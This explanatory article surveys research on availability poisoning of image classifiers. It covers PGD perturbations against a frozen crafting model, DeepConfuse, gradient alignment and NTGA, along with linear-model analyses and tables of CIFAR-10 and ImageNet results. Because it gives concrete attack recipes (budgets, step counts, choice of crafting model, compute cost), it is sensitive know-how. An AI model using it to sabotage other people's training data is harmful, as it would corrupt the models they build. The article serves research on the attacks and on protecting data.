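In an appendix, Fowl and colleagues vary the recipe and measure the clean accuracy of new learners on CIFAR-10. All the images in this table have a budget of 8/255 and keep their original labels, so lower numbers mean more effective perturbations:

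| Attack on the crafting model | ResNet-18 learner | VGG19 learner |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 250 steps | 6.25% | 10.98% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 9.87% | 16.06% |
| PGD, 50 steps | 16.53% | 25.10% |
| Carlini-Wagner loss | 48.40% | 59.82% |
| FGSM | 76.35% | 65.32% |
| "Feature explosion" loss | 83.26% | 82.41% |

The Carlini-Wagner loss, an alternative to cross-entropy, uses the gap between class scores. Its effect varied a lot with the network being trained, and a third network, GoogLeNet, fell to 19.25%.

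Going from 50 to 250 steps still improved the images as training data, although extra steps can add little when the aim is only to fool a finished network. Against the undefended CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, 20 steps barely did better than seven. An image keeps improving as training data after the crafting model gets it wrong, probably because further steps strengthen the pattern for the wrong class and make it easier for a new model to find.

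Training programs usually flip images at random and crop them slightly differently in each epoch, which moves the perturbation around. A perturbation that works only in one exact position might then lose its effect. Fowl and colleagues therefore apply random changes of this kind, called data augmentation, during the attack as well. At each step the program transforms the perturbed image, runs it through the crafting model, and carries the gradient back through the transformation to the original pixels. For a flip this only means flipping the gradient back. The objective becomes

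$$\max_{\delta \in S}\; \text{average over transformations } T \text{ of } L(\theta^*, T(x+\delta), y)$$

Fowl and colleagues found only a small benefit from augmentation during the attack when they tested it with SignAdam, a variant of PGD that smooths the gradient over several steps. A ResNet-18 learner reached 6.17% accuracy with augmentation and 6.96% without it. Across five learners the difference was between 0.7 and 1.4 percentage points, so 250-step perturbations seem to remain fairly effective under crops and flips even when made without augmentation.

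### The crafting model

The person making the dataset often won't know which architecture the learner will have. This turned out to matter less than one might expect. Fowl and colleagues made perturbations with five crafting networks and tested each set on several learners:

| Crafting model | VGG19 learner | ResNet-18 learner | MobileNetV2 learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10.98% | 6.25% | 6.11% |
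| ResNet-50 | 17.86% | 9.71% | 6.82% |
| VGG19 | 20.88% | 18.53% | 17.59% |
| MobileNetV2 | 21.66% | 12.42% | 9.60% |
| Small convolutional network | 15.43% | 10.05% | 7.95% |

Matching the crafting model's architecture to the learner's brought no advantage. Perturbations from the ResNet-18 worked better on a VGG19 learner than perturbations from another VGG19, and the ResNet-18 was the best crafting model for all five learners in the full comparison.

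How the crafting model was trained matters much more. When Fowl and colleagues replaced the ordinary ResNet-18 with an adversarially trained one, the learners reached between 77.70% and 85.58% accuracy, so the perturbations lost most of their effect. Training on target labels also works poorly when the crafting model is robust. For Ilyas and colleagues, switching to a robust crafting model cut the learner's clean accuracy from 63.3% to 25.2% with random targets, and from 43.7% to 5.8% with the permutation. An attack within the budget rarely changes a robust model's prediction, so it adds little that a learner could associate with the target class.

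### What a fixed dataset costs

Each PGD step requires one gradient per image, so 250 steps on 50,000 images take 12.5 million gradient computations, equivalent to 250 passes over the data. Training the crafting model for 40 epochs adds 2 million, and training one learner for 100 epochs takes 5 million. Perturbing the images is therefore the largest part of the computation, and every restart of the attack adds another 12.5 million. The 100-step attack of Ilyas and colleagues takes 5 million.

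Fowl and colleagues report that making a typical perturbed CIFAR-10 dataset takes about six hours on four RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards, including the time to train the crafting model. Starting from an already trained model and running the attack only once per image cuts the total GPU time by a factor of about eight, to roughly three hours on a single card, though fewer restarts may weaken the perturbations.

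ImageNet requires far more computation. Running 250 steps on each of its training images would take about 320 million gradient computations. The published code splits the images into 52 subsets of about 25,000, and each subset takes one to three days, so one machine processing them one at a time would need 52 to 156 days. The perturbed dataset takes up more than 200 GB.

The attack has to run on the training set only once, because any number of learners can train on the saved images. Adversarial training repeats its attack in every epoch and for every new learner.

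### Why the perturbations must be consistent

Adding random noise of up to 8/255 to training images lowers a model's accuracy only slightly. In experiments by Fowl and colleagues, a ResNet-18 reached 90.52% accuracy when trained on noisy CIFAR-10 images and 94.56% when trained on clean ones. PGD perturbations are no larger than this noise, but they are related to the labels consistently across images.

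Each training image changes a model's weights slightly, and these changes add up most when they point in the same direction. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. If all 5,000 contain the same faint pattern, its total contribution to a linear model's first update is 5,000 times that of one image. If the patterns are random and independent, their contributions mostly cancel, and the total is only about √5,000, or 71, times that of one image.

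*Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) uses a simplified model with two classes, +1 and −1, in which the effect can be calculated. Every input has one strong feature, whose average equals the label, and $d$ weak features, whose averages are only η times the label. Each feature has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The weak features are "non-robust", meaning that they help predict the label but a small perturbation can reverse them.

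With η = 0.01 and $d$ = 40,000, the best classifier on clean data is right 98.7% of the time, mostly thanks to the weak features. Now shift every weak feature by 0.02 against the label. Their averages change from 0.01 to −0.01 times the label, and a learner that fits the shifted data gives them negative weights. On clean data, its accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1 - d\eta^2}{\sqrt{1 + d\eta^2}}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1-4}{\sqrt{5}}\right) \approx 9\%$$

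where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Random guessing would score 50%. If a coin toss decides the direction of each shift instead, half the values move towards the label and half away from it. The averages stay at 0.01, and the learner ends up with almost the same weights as on clean data, even though every value has moved just as far.

Real perturbations show this consistency. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) fitted a linear model to the perturbations alone, giving each the original label of its image. The model correctly classified 91.5% of the untargeted perturbations and 100% of the targeted ones, but only 49.9% of the clean images. The perturbations are therefore much easier to classify than the images they are added to. Yu and colleagues then replaced PGD with simple artificial patterns that were similar within each class and different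 between classes. These worked about as well as the existing attacks, and producing them for ImageNet took seconds.

Huang and colleagues also tested consistency without the attack, using random noise. Noise drawn separately for each image did not stop a network from learning CIFAR-10, but one random pattern shared by all images of a class did, at least after about 15 epochs.

Huang and colleagues also found the same split with PGD: untargeted perturbations made image by image did not prevent learning, while one shared perturbation per class kept clean accuracy at or below 50%. This result is harder to reconcile with that of Fowl and colleagues. Huang and colleagues explain the failure by the lack of an explicit link between label and noise when every image has its own noise. That explanation is incomplete, because Yu and colleagues found a strong link in perturbations made image by image.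 The number of steps may account for part of the difference, since Huang and colleagues used 20, and Fowl and colleagues tested no step counts between FGSM's single step and 50. An unlucky starting point is another possibility, given how much untargeted attacks vary.

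## What does a model learn from fixed perturbed images that keep their original labels?

A model trained on such images learns to predict the label from the perturbation. It fits its training set almost perfectly, but it misclassifies most ordinary images and can score below random guessing. Changing training data so that models trained on it perform badly in general is called availability poisoning. Fowl and colleagues got the most striking early results by running ordinary PGD against a frozen network, which worked better than several methods designed for the purpose.

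### The two-level problem

Written out in full, the attacker's task has one optimisation inside another:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \text{average of } L\big(\theta(\delta), x, y\big) \text{ over ordinary images}, \qquad \theta(\delta)=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_i L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

In the inner problem, the learner trains on the perturbed images with their original labels, which produces the weights $\theta(\delta)$. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses perturbations within the budget to make these weights perform as badly as possible on ordinary images. The inner problem has an exact solution for a few simple models, but the attacker has to approximate the solution for a deep network.

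*Learning to Confuse* (Feng, Cai and Zhou, 2019) introduced DeepConfuse, a method that trains a generator network to take an image and output a perturbation for it. The method first trains a stand-in classifier on perturbed images, recording its weights along the way. At each recorded point, it calculates how one more update on perturbed images would change the classifier's loss on clean images, then adjusts the generator to raise that loss. The whole process runs 500 times, each time with a new classifier.

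DeepConfuse lowered the clean accuracy of a small CIFAR-10 network from 77.28% to 28.77% with a perturbation budget of about 8/255. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 99.32% to 0.25% with a much larger budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Random guessing would have scored about 10%, so the MNIST network had learned something that reliably produced wrong answers. The perturbations also worked on other kinds of model, including random forests, which combine many decision trees.

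Feng and colleagues then gave the trained classifiers the perturbations alone. The classifiers still predicted the label of the image each perturbation was made for 95.15% of the time on the MNIST test set and 72.98% of the time on CIFAR-10. In another experiment, they trained the generator to make the classifier classify every digit as the next one up, and it did so on 79.7% of clean test digits.

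A second approach came from Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Preventing Unauthorized Use of Proprietary Data*. They started from the observation that a perturbed image harms the learner only through the weight updates it causes. They took a network trained on clean data, computed the update that would make it worse at classifying clean images, and searched for perturbations whose ordinary training update points the same way:

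$$\min_{\delta}\; 1-\cos\Big(\nabla_\theta L'(\text{clean images}),\; \nabla_\theta L(\text{perturbed images})\Big)$$

Here $L' = -\log(1-p_y)$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct label, so lowering $L'$ lowers $p_y$. A learner that trains normally on the perturbed images should then unlearn the clean ones.

This method, called gradient alignment, reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet from 65.70% to 37.58% at 8/255, and to 27.49% at 16/255. On CIFAR-10 the result depended on the training procedure. Accuracy fell from 93.16% to 36.83% under the researchers' own procedure, but only to 55.34% under an independent one from a public code repository.

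### Attacking a frozen model instead

In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl and colleagues dropped the inner problem and ran 250 steps of PGD against a frozen crafting model. Their objective does not include the learner, so images that fool a trained network might have been harmless, or even useful, as training data.

The table gives the clean accuracy of five kinds of learner on CIFAR-10. "Class-targeted" means the attack pushed all images of one class towards the same other class. All images kept their original labels.

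| Training images | VGG19 | ResNet-18 | GoogLeNet | DenseNet-121 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.24% | 94.56% | 94.68% | 94.90% | 92.31% |
| Untargeted, 4/255 | 52.97% | 40.14% | 41.06% | 42.91% | 33.99% |
| Class-targeted, 4/255 | 28.49% | 23.79% | 23.05% | 20.90% | 20.53% |
| Untargeted, 8/255 | 10.98% | 6.25% | 7.03% | 7.16% | 6.11% |
| Class-targeted, 8/255 | 7.03% | 7.25% | 7.08% | 6.22% | 7.15% |

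Choosing target classes makes a large difference at 4/255. At 8/255, nearly every learner scores below the 10% expected from random guessing, so there is little accuracy left to remove.

Random noise was a demanding comparison because it moved every value by the full 8 steps, and it left a ResNet-18 with 90.52% accuracy. PGD perturbations also end up with most values at the limit, so the two differ much more in direction than in size. Compared with the clean accuracy of 94.56%, the noise lowered accuracy by about 4 percentage points, but the true drop may be smaller. The same 90.52% appears in the gradient alignment paper, where the clean accuracy was 93.16%, which would make the drop about 2.6 points.

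In a comparison by Fowl and colleagues at 8/255, PGD reduced accuracy much more than three other methods. A ResNet-18 trained on the PGD images reached 6.25% accuracy, compared with 19.85% for the unlearnable examples of Huang's group, 31.10% for DeepConfuse and 53.67% for gradient alignment.

The ranking of the attacks is less certain than the basic effect. In tests by Tao and colleagues, their own class-targeted attack at the same budget lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.62% to 15.70%, and DeepConfuse was about as effective, lowering it to 15.76%. A shorter attack might explain part of the difference, since 50 steps of PGD left 16.53% accuracy in Fowl's group's experiments. The frozen-model attack is clearly faster. Tao's group needed 38.5 minutes to train a CIFAR-10 crafting model and perturb the dataset, compared with about five days for DeepConfuse.

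Another contemporary method, the neural tangent generalization attack (NTGA), replaces the learner with a mathematical approximation of very wide networks, whose training outcome can be calculated with a formula. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (Hapuarachchi and Xiong, 2026) finds that several other attacks outperform NTGA but rates it as able to challenge the frozen-model attack. That rating is hard to reconcile with the measurements in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2023), where a ResNet-18 reached 40.78% accuracy after training on NTGA images and 7.96% after training on class-targeted PGD images.

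### Why targets matter more on ImageNet

On ImageNet, the choice between untargeted and class-targeted attacks decides whether the method works well at all. These are the results for a ResNet-18 learner, which reaches 66.56% on clean images:

| Budget | Untargeted | Class-targeted |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 45.07% | 3.57% |
| 8/255 | 36.63% | 1.45% |

Giving every class a target helps far more than doubling the budget of the untargeted attack. The untargeted attack is also not much better than gradient alignment, which left 37.58% after a shorter training run. With the same 40 epochs of training, the class-targeted attack left 1.57%.

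Fowl and colleagues hypothesize that the gap arises because untargeted attacks tend to push most images into a few classes, which puts the same pattern under many labels. This would also fit the dependence of untargeted attacks on their random starting point, because they suspect that the starting point affects which wrong class each image reaches. In an effective untargeted dataset that they examined, the images had spread over many classes.

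### The learner fits its training images and fails on the originals

A ResNet-18 trained on PGD-perturbed images correctly labeled 99.99% of them, and the other four architectures reached at least 99.94%. Their poor accuracy on ordinary images therefore doesn't come from a failure to train. By contrast, Huang's group and the designers of TensorClog, an older poisoning method, had tried to prevent training by leaving the learner with almost no loss to reduce or by making its gradients vanish.

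Fowl and colleagues then tested the same network on the clean originals of its training images. It classified 6.16% of them correctly, about the same as on test images it had never seen. An overfitted network ordinarily does well on its training images and badly on new ones, but this one did badly on both once the perturbations were removed.

The clean photograph of a dog is therefore an adversarial example for the learner, which classifies the perturbed version easily but makes an error when the perturbation, a change of at most 8/255, is subtracted. For the crafting model, the original is easy and the perturbed version is the adversarial example.

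A network trained on images with random noise classifies clean images well, even though noisy images are also unlike natural ones. This is evidence against the explanation that a network trained only on attack-perturbed images does poorly on natural images simply because it has not seen any.

### The mistakes mirror the attack

Fowl and colleagues propose instead that the perturbation adds features of another class, which the model learns to associate with the wrong label. Suppose the attack pushes every picture of a dog towards "cat" and the pictures keep the label "dog". The model then learns to associate the cat pattern with the label "dog". As a result, it labels an ordinary picture of a cat, which contains the same kind of pattern, as "dog".

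The learner's errors run in the opposite direction to the attack. The attack made the crafting model classify dogs as cats, so the learner classifies clean cats as dogs. Researchers can check this prediction class by class. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the attack pushed cats towards frogs and frogs towards trucks, so the learner should call clean frogs cats and clean trucks frogs.

The group compared the crafting model's predictions on the perturbed images with the learner's predictions on clean test images. Both networks confused the same pairs of classes, although they had been trained separately. A learner that always followed this pattern would have had 0% accuracy on clean images, so the observed 7.25% means that other features still determined some predictions. Relabeling each image with the attack's target class restores much of the accuracy, which further supports this explanation.

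The mirrored mistakes also distinguish PGD perturbations from other patterns that ruin a dataset. Yu and colleagues explain availability poisoning as shortcut learning, in which a network relies on an easy clue that happens to predict the training labels, such as grass in pictures of cows. Perturbations that a linear model can sort by label would be a very easy clue. A model that relied on a clue absent from ordinary images should do about as well as guessing on them. With one random pattern per class, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured 10.03% clean accuracy and Tao and colleagues measured 10.12%, both about the level of guessing. The scores of 6% or 7% with PGD perturbations are too low for a missing clue to explain, so the model must be using something in ordinary images that points to the wrong label.

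The two accounts are compatible so far, because a PGD perturbation can be an easy clue and also resemble something in pictures of the target class. But the claim that such clues must be linearly separable, meaning that a linear model can sort them by label, is too strong. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested "autoregressive" perturbations, which a fixed formula generates by computing each pixel value from its neighbours. A linear model could match only 39.58% of these to their labels, compared with 53.88% of clean pictures. A ResNet-18 trained on images with these perturbations still reached only 13.77% accuracy on clean images. A small convolutional network can sort the same perturbations, so they may still be simple in a broader sense.

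### The reversal in a linear model

In the two-class model of Tao and colleagues, shifting the weak features against the label made the learner give them negative weights. Removing the model's one strong feature makes the reversal complete. In this simpler version, the label $y$ is +1 or −1, and each input has 3,072 coordinates, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image. Each coordinate equals $0.02y$ plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, so a single coordinate is almost useless for predicting the label, but all of them together are quite informative.

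On clean data, the best classifier adds up the coordinates and answers with the sign of the sum. The sum has an average of $3072 \times 0.02y$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3072}$, so the accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(0.02\sqrt{3072}\right) = \Phi(1.11) \approx 87\%$$

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution.

Now take this classifier as the crafting model and attack it with a budget of 0.03. To raise the loss, the attack moves every coordinate against the label, by $-0.03y$. The average of each coordinate changes from $0.02y$ to

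$$0.02y - 0.03y = -0.01y$$

A new learner receives these inputs with their original labels. Every coordinate now has a slight negative relationship with the label, so the best the learner can do is to add up the coordinates and answer with the opposite sign. On the perturbed data this rule is right $\Phi(0.01\sqrt{3072}) \approx 71\%$ of the time. On clean data it gives

$$\Phi\!\left(-0.02\sqrt{3072}\right) = \Phi(-1.11) \approx 13\%$$

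In the two-class version of the mirrored mistakes, the learner always gives the opposite answer to the crafting model, so it is wrong wherever the crafting model is right.

These figures assume unlimited training examples. With a finite number, the learner has to estimate the direction of each coordinate from noisy data. If it estimates this by averaging $y$ times the input, its clean accuracy is about 37% with 1,000 examples and about 16% with 50,000. More perturbed data lowers this learner's clean accuracy because it learns the reversed relationship more precisely.

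### Where the linear model is too simple

The example shows how a tiny shift can turn useful information against the learner, but several of its predictions fail for real networks.

It predicts a sudden change at a budget of 0.02. Any smaller budget leaves every coordinate pointing the right way, and the learner still reaches 87% accuracy with enough data, while any larger budget reverses every coordinate. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 falls more gradually, from 94.56% to 40.14% at 4/255 and to 6.25% at 8/255. Real features presumably differ in strength, so a larger budget reverses more of them.

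For a linear classifier, the number of steps would not matter either, because the gradient keeps the same sign everywhere and FGSM and 250 steps of PGD produce the same perturbation. On CIFAR-10, however, FGSM did far less damage than PGD.

Linear models also don't fully explain the effect of helpful perturbations. Shifting every coordinate by 0.03 towards the label would raise its average to $0.05y$, and the learner would end up with the same rule and the same 87% accuracy. Tao and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 by using the crafting model to make each image look more like its own class, and clean accuracy fell from 94.62% to 61.35%. Their linear model predicts some loss, because the learner gives the strong feature too little weight when the weak ones look more reliable than they are. But with noise of standard deviation 1 and a shift of twice the weak features' average, the predicted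 loss never exceeds about 3.5 percentage points, compared with 33 on CIFAR-10.

*Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (Hayes, 2020) gives a more general reason for caution. Hayes studied the same kind of data and classifier but recomputed the perturbations during training. In one experiment, the inputs had 100 coordinates and the budget was 1.5 times each coordinate's average, the same ratio as 0.03 to 0.02. Fixed perturbations of that size would have reversed every coordinate, but the classifier trained with recomputed ones reached perfect accuracy on clean test data after about 10 epochs.

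The difference arises because the recomputed attack depends on the sign of the current weight. While the weight is positive, the attack pushes it down in small steps. Once it turns negative, the attack reverses and pushes it up along with the clean data, so the weight jumps well above zero. In a worked example from Hayes, the weight is positive at five of every six steps, so training will probably stop at a step where the classifier is right.

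By contrast, when Hayes trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with recomputed perturbations of 127/255, its accuracy never rose above 10%. This failure is expected, because a budget that large could turn almost any picture into uniform grey. It is more surprising that the linear classifier learns from data that looks almost entirely mislabeled. Success or failure in the linear model is therefore weak evidence about a deep network, especially when the training procedure changes.

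### Useful features in a failing network

A network trained on perturbed images can learn useful features even if it classifies few clean images correctly. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the class-targeted images from Fowl's group, froze everything except the last layer, which turns features into class scores, and fitted a new last layer to 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy on clean test images rose from 7.96% to 69.99%. The same procedure with an untrained network gave 35.97%, so training on the perturbed images had greatly improved the features.

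These features kept improving during training, though clean accuracy stayed below 10%. Like the mirrored mistakes, this suggests that the network learns to detect patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures but connects them to the wrong labels. A new last layer can connect them to the right ones.

Some poisoned datasets produce worse features than these. A network trained on the unlearnable examples from Huang's group, which are perturbed image by image, reached at most 39.56% accuracy with a new last layer, barely above an untrained network. Training with one random pattern per class gave up to 66.79%, but only with weights saved early in training, before the network came to rely mainly on the artificial patterns.

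The 69.99% is better evidence of what the network contains than of how to repair it. In a separate experiment, Fowl and colleagues trained a network from scratch on a tenth of the clean CIFAR-10 training set, also 5,000 images, and it reached 82.30%.

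## What does a model learn when each image carries the attack's target label?

A model trained on perturbed images labeled with the attack's target class learns to classify many ordinary images correctly, even though most of its training labels look wrong to a person. The same perturbed images can ruin a model when they keep their original labels. Ilyas and colleagues designed this experiment to test whether perturbations contain patterns that help predict the target class. A separate dispute is whether such patterns belong to the data or only to the model used to craft the perturbations.

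### The experiment

Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on clean CIFAR-10 images and used it as the crafting model. They ran targeted PGD on each training image with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and steps of length 0.1. They then trained a new network on the perturbed images, each labeled with its attack's target, and tested it on unmodified test images with correct labels.

In the random-target version, the program draws each image's target from all ten classes, including the true one, so about one image in ten keeps its correct label by chance. Without the perturbations, the labels would be unrelated to the images, and a model trained on them should score about 10% on the test set.

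### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define the terms behind the experiment for two classes, labeled +1 and −1. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a single number, such as a measure of how furry the picture is. They shift and scale every feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data.

A feature is **useful** if, for some ρ above zero,

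$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho$$

In other words, the number tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. The average is 0 for a feature unrelated to the label and can't exceed 1. A feature that reliably has the wrong sign becomes useful when multiplied by −1.

A feature is **robustly useful** if, for some γ above zero,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\inf_{\delta \in S}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\,\Big] \ge \gamma$$

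An attacker who sees each image and its label chooses the allowed perturbation that most harms this feature. The feature is robust if it still has the right sign on average after these perturbations.

A **useful, non-robust** feature has an average clearly above zero on clean images and below zero under attack. It helps classify clean images, but an attacker can make it indicate the wrong class.

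The linear model from the previous section illustrates the difference. Each of its 3,072 coordinates equals $0.02y$ plus noise, and the feature is their sum, scaled to a variance of 1. On clean data, the feature's usefulness is about 0.74. An attack with a budget of 0.03 lowers this to −0.37, so the feature is non-robust. With a budget of 0.01, its usefulness would be +0.37 and it would count as robust, so calling a feature robust means little without stating the budget.

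Ordinary training uses any feature that helps lower the loss, whether or not it is robust. No term in the loss gives more weight to whiskers than to a faint texture.

Under these definitions, a feature can count as both useful and non-robust even if its non-robust part doesn't help predict the label. One example is the sum of a robust feature, such as a whisker detector, and the strength of a faint pattern that is easy to change but unrelated to the label. The whisker detector makes the sum useful, while the pattern makes it non-robust. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this gap but argue that their experiment closes it in practice, because if the attack had changed only useless patterns, a model trained on the results would have learned nothing that carried over to ordinary images.

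### Random targets and a fixed permutation

In these terms, the random-target dataset and the permuted one, which moves every class to the next, differ as follows:

| Feature of the clean images | Random targets | Permutation |
|---|---|---|
| Useful, non-robust | Agrees with the new label | Agrees with the new label |
| Robustly useful | Unrelated to the new label | Points to the wrong class |

These were the clean accuracies:

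| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Permutation | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet merges some of ImageNet's classes into nine groups, such as dogs, birds and insects, and the attack on it had an ℓ2 budget of 3. Its results are harder to interpret than those for CIFAR-10. Dogs make up 118 of the 203 original classes, so unless the researchers rebalanced the test images, a model that always answered "dog" would be right about 58% of the time. The model trained on permuted labels probably didn't reach 64.4% that way, because the permutation gives the dog images another label.

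The permutation is the harder test because a learner can fit it by recognising cats and calling them deer. It also addresses the objection that, in the random-target result, the attack might have added a trace of the target's visible features, such as a hint of antlers. With random targets, no other visible feature predicts the label, so a model could learn to rely on that trace. Under the permutation, the cat's own visible features also predict the label "deer", so a model could rely on those instead.

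Ilyas and colleagues also tested which rule the learner had picked up by scoring it on a test set with every label moved to the next class. It gave the shifted label for 16.2% of the images, the correct label for 43.7%, and another wrong label for the remaining 40% or so. When they made the perturbations with an adversarially trained crafting model, the learner gave the shifted label for 65.5% and the correct label for 5.8%. So the learner can learn from the visible content, and does so when the perturbation contains little it can use. With an ordinary crafting model, it relies more on the perturbation.

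Two details of the method make the accuracies more credible. Ilyas and colleagues report accuracy at the end of training, not the best value during it, because they couldn't use images held out from the perturbed set to tell when clean accuracy peaks. They also tested on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set collected by other researchers, in case years of tuning on the original test set had inflated its scores. The model trained on random targets scored 55% on CIFAR-10.1, and the one trained on permuted targets scored 44%.

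Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, repeated the experiment with other kinds of budget and other datasets, including Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. One of the budgets, the ℓ0 budget, limits how many pixels the attack may change but lets it change those pixels a lot.

| Dataset and targets | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | ℓ0 |
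|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random | 77.1% | 77.2% | 54.9% |
| CIFAR-10, permutation | 42.8% | 51.5% | 16.8% |
| MNIST, random | 92.9% | 89.1% | 28.4% |
| MNIST, permutation | 38.4% | 10.3% | 0.71% |
| Fashion-MNIST, random | 54.8% | 61.4% | 10.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, permutation | 25.1% | 22.9% | 1.31% |

Their random targets always differed from the true class, which makes the visible content slightly misleading. The CIFAR-10 learner still did better than the one in the original experiment, perhaps because they used a different network, a WideResNet. The permutation lowered accuracy in every case. On MNIST with a few changed pixels, accuracy fell below 1%, far worse than guessing, so the learner had presumably relied on the visible digit. The effect occurs on all three datasets, but it depends a good deal on how strong the perturbation is relative to the visible content.

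### The linear model with target labels

The linear model gives the same result in a form that can be checked by hand. Toss a coin for each input to choose its target $t$, and let the attack push it towards that target with a budget of 0.03. Every coordinate becomes

$$x_j = 0.02\,y + 0.03\,t + \text{noise}$$

The learner sees only $t$ as the label. Since $t$ has nothing to do with $y$, the first term averages out:

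$$\mathbb{E}[\,t\,x_j\,] = 0.02\,\mathbb{E}[\,t\,y\,] + 0.03 = 0.03$$

Every coordinate has a slight positive correlation with the label, so the best rule is again to predict the sign of their sum. The crafting model uses the same rule, which is right about 87% of the time on clean data. The learner therefore matches the crafting model's clean accuracy, even though its training labels were chosen by coin toss.

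With two classes, the permutation always makes the target the opposite of the true label, $t = -y$. Each coordinate then averages $-0.02t + 0.03t = 0.01t$. The sign is still right, but the visible content has cancelled two thirds of the signal. That makes no difference with unlimited data, but it does for a learner that has to estimate each weight by averaging the label times the input:

| Label on the perturbed input | Average of label × coordinate | Clean accuracy, 1,000 examples | 50,000 examples | Unlimited |
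|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.01 | 37% | 16% | 13% |
| Random target | +0.03 | 78% | 86% | 87% |
| Opposite class as target | +0.01 | 63% | 84% | 87% |

The first and last rows have identical inputs and differ only in their labels. The result in the last row also depends on the budget. Below 0.02, the perturbation can't outweigh the content, and the learner would give the opposite of the correct answer. Random targets work at any budget, given enough data.

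The linear model wrongly predicts no loss of accuracy compared with clean training. When Ilyas and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with random targets, accuracy fell by 32 percentage points. A likely reason for the discrepancy is that every coordinate in the linear model is non-robust, so the attack can rewrite all of them. A photograph also has robust features, such as ears and wheels, and learning those doesn't help predict random targets.

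### Relabeling the images that ruined a learner

Fowl and colleagues made the comparison between the first and last rows on real images. They took the untargeted CIFAR-10 images that had left a ResNet-18 with 6.25% clean accuracy and changed only the labels, replacing them with the crafting model's predictions. Accuracy rose to 75.69% when each label was the full list of predicted probabilities and to 78.98% when it was just the most probable class. The other four architectures reached 74.33% to 78.55% with single-class labels.

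Correcting the labels is not a defence, because it requires the crafting model, and training that model takes the clean data that the perturbations were supposed to protect.

The recovery could also have come from the labels alone. Labels produced by a trained network contain some information about where that network draws the boundaries between classes, whatever the images are, so the learner might be copying the crafting model even if the perturbations contained no features of their own. To test this, Fowl and colleagues had the CIFAR-10 crafting model label SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, and trained new networks on those images and labels. A ResNet-18 reached 30.19% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the best learner, a GoogLeNet, reached 40.71%.

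Both figures are far below what the relabeled CIFAR-10 images gave, which supports the view that the perturbed images contain useful features. But they are also three to four times what guessing would give, even though the images show digits, so some copying does occur. House numbers look nothing like animals and vehicles, so they may be a poor way to probe the crafting model, and pictures closer to CIFAR-10 might pass on more. The control therefore shows that copying can account for some of the recovery, but not how much.

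### Recognising cats without a picture of one

In a further experiment, Fowl and colleagues gave their class-targeted images the target labels, so that pictures of airplanes were labeled "cat", pictures of cats "frog", and pictures of frogs "truck". They then deleted all the pictures of cats and trained a new network on the rest.

The network could still classify ordinary test pictures of cats as cats, even though it had never seen one and had learned the label only from pictures of airplanes perturbed towards "cat".

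The network failed on frogs. It had no training images labeled "frog", because the only ones were the deleted cats. It tended to classify ordinary frogs as trucks, the label on the frog pictures in its training set. It thus recognised one class by what it had learned from perturbations and misclassified another by its visible content. This fits the results on the permuted dataset of Ilyas and colleagues, where the learner made some mistakes of the same kind.

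### A theory of learning from perturbations

The linear model depends on data in a very convenient form. In the first of two theoretical papers, Kumano and colleagues proved a similar result for a neural network with one hidden layer and a fixed last layer. The network sorts inputs into two classes and trains for an unlimited time in infinitely small steps. They also assume that the training inputs are nearly orthogonal, meaning that the inner product of any two, $\langle x_n, x_k\rangle$, is close to zero.

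An earlier theorem shows that such a network ends up with a linear boundary. It classifies a new input $z$ by the sign of

$$F(z) = \sum_n \lambda_n\, y_n \langle x_n, z\rangle$$

where every $\lambda_n$ is positive. The network in effect measures how similar $z$ is to each training input and adds up the similarities, with a plus sign for one class and a minus sign for the other.

An ℓ2 attack on this boundary moves every input along the same line, in the direction $\sum_n \lambda_n y_n x_n$ or its opposite. The perturbation looks like noise, but it is a weighted sum of the whole training set, with the correct labels as signs. Training a second network on the perturbed inputs and their target labels then gives the decision function

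$$F_{\text{adv}}(z) = \underbrace{\frac{\sum_n \lambda'_n\, t_n \langle x_n, z\rangle}{\sum_n \lambda'_n}}_{\text{from the mislabeled images}} \;+\; \underbrace{\varepsilon\,\frac{F(z)}{\lVert \sum_n \lambda_n y_n x_n\rVert}}_{\text{from the perturbations}}$$

where the $\lambda'_n$ are the second network's own positive weights. The second term always has the sign of the clean network's answer. With random targets, the pluses and minuses in the first term mostly cancel. For a test input that is weakly similar to all the training inputs, the first term shrinks at least as fast as $1/N$ as the number of training inputs $N$ grows, and the second only as $1/\sqrt{N}$. With enough inputs, the perturbations decide the answer. The main exceptions are test inputs that closely resemble a few training inputs and have little in common with the rest.

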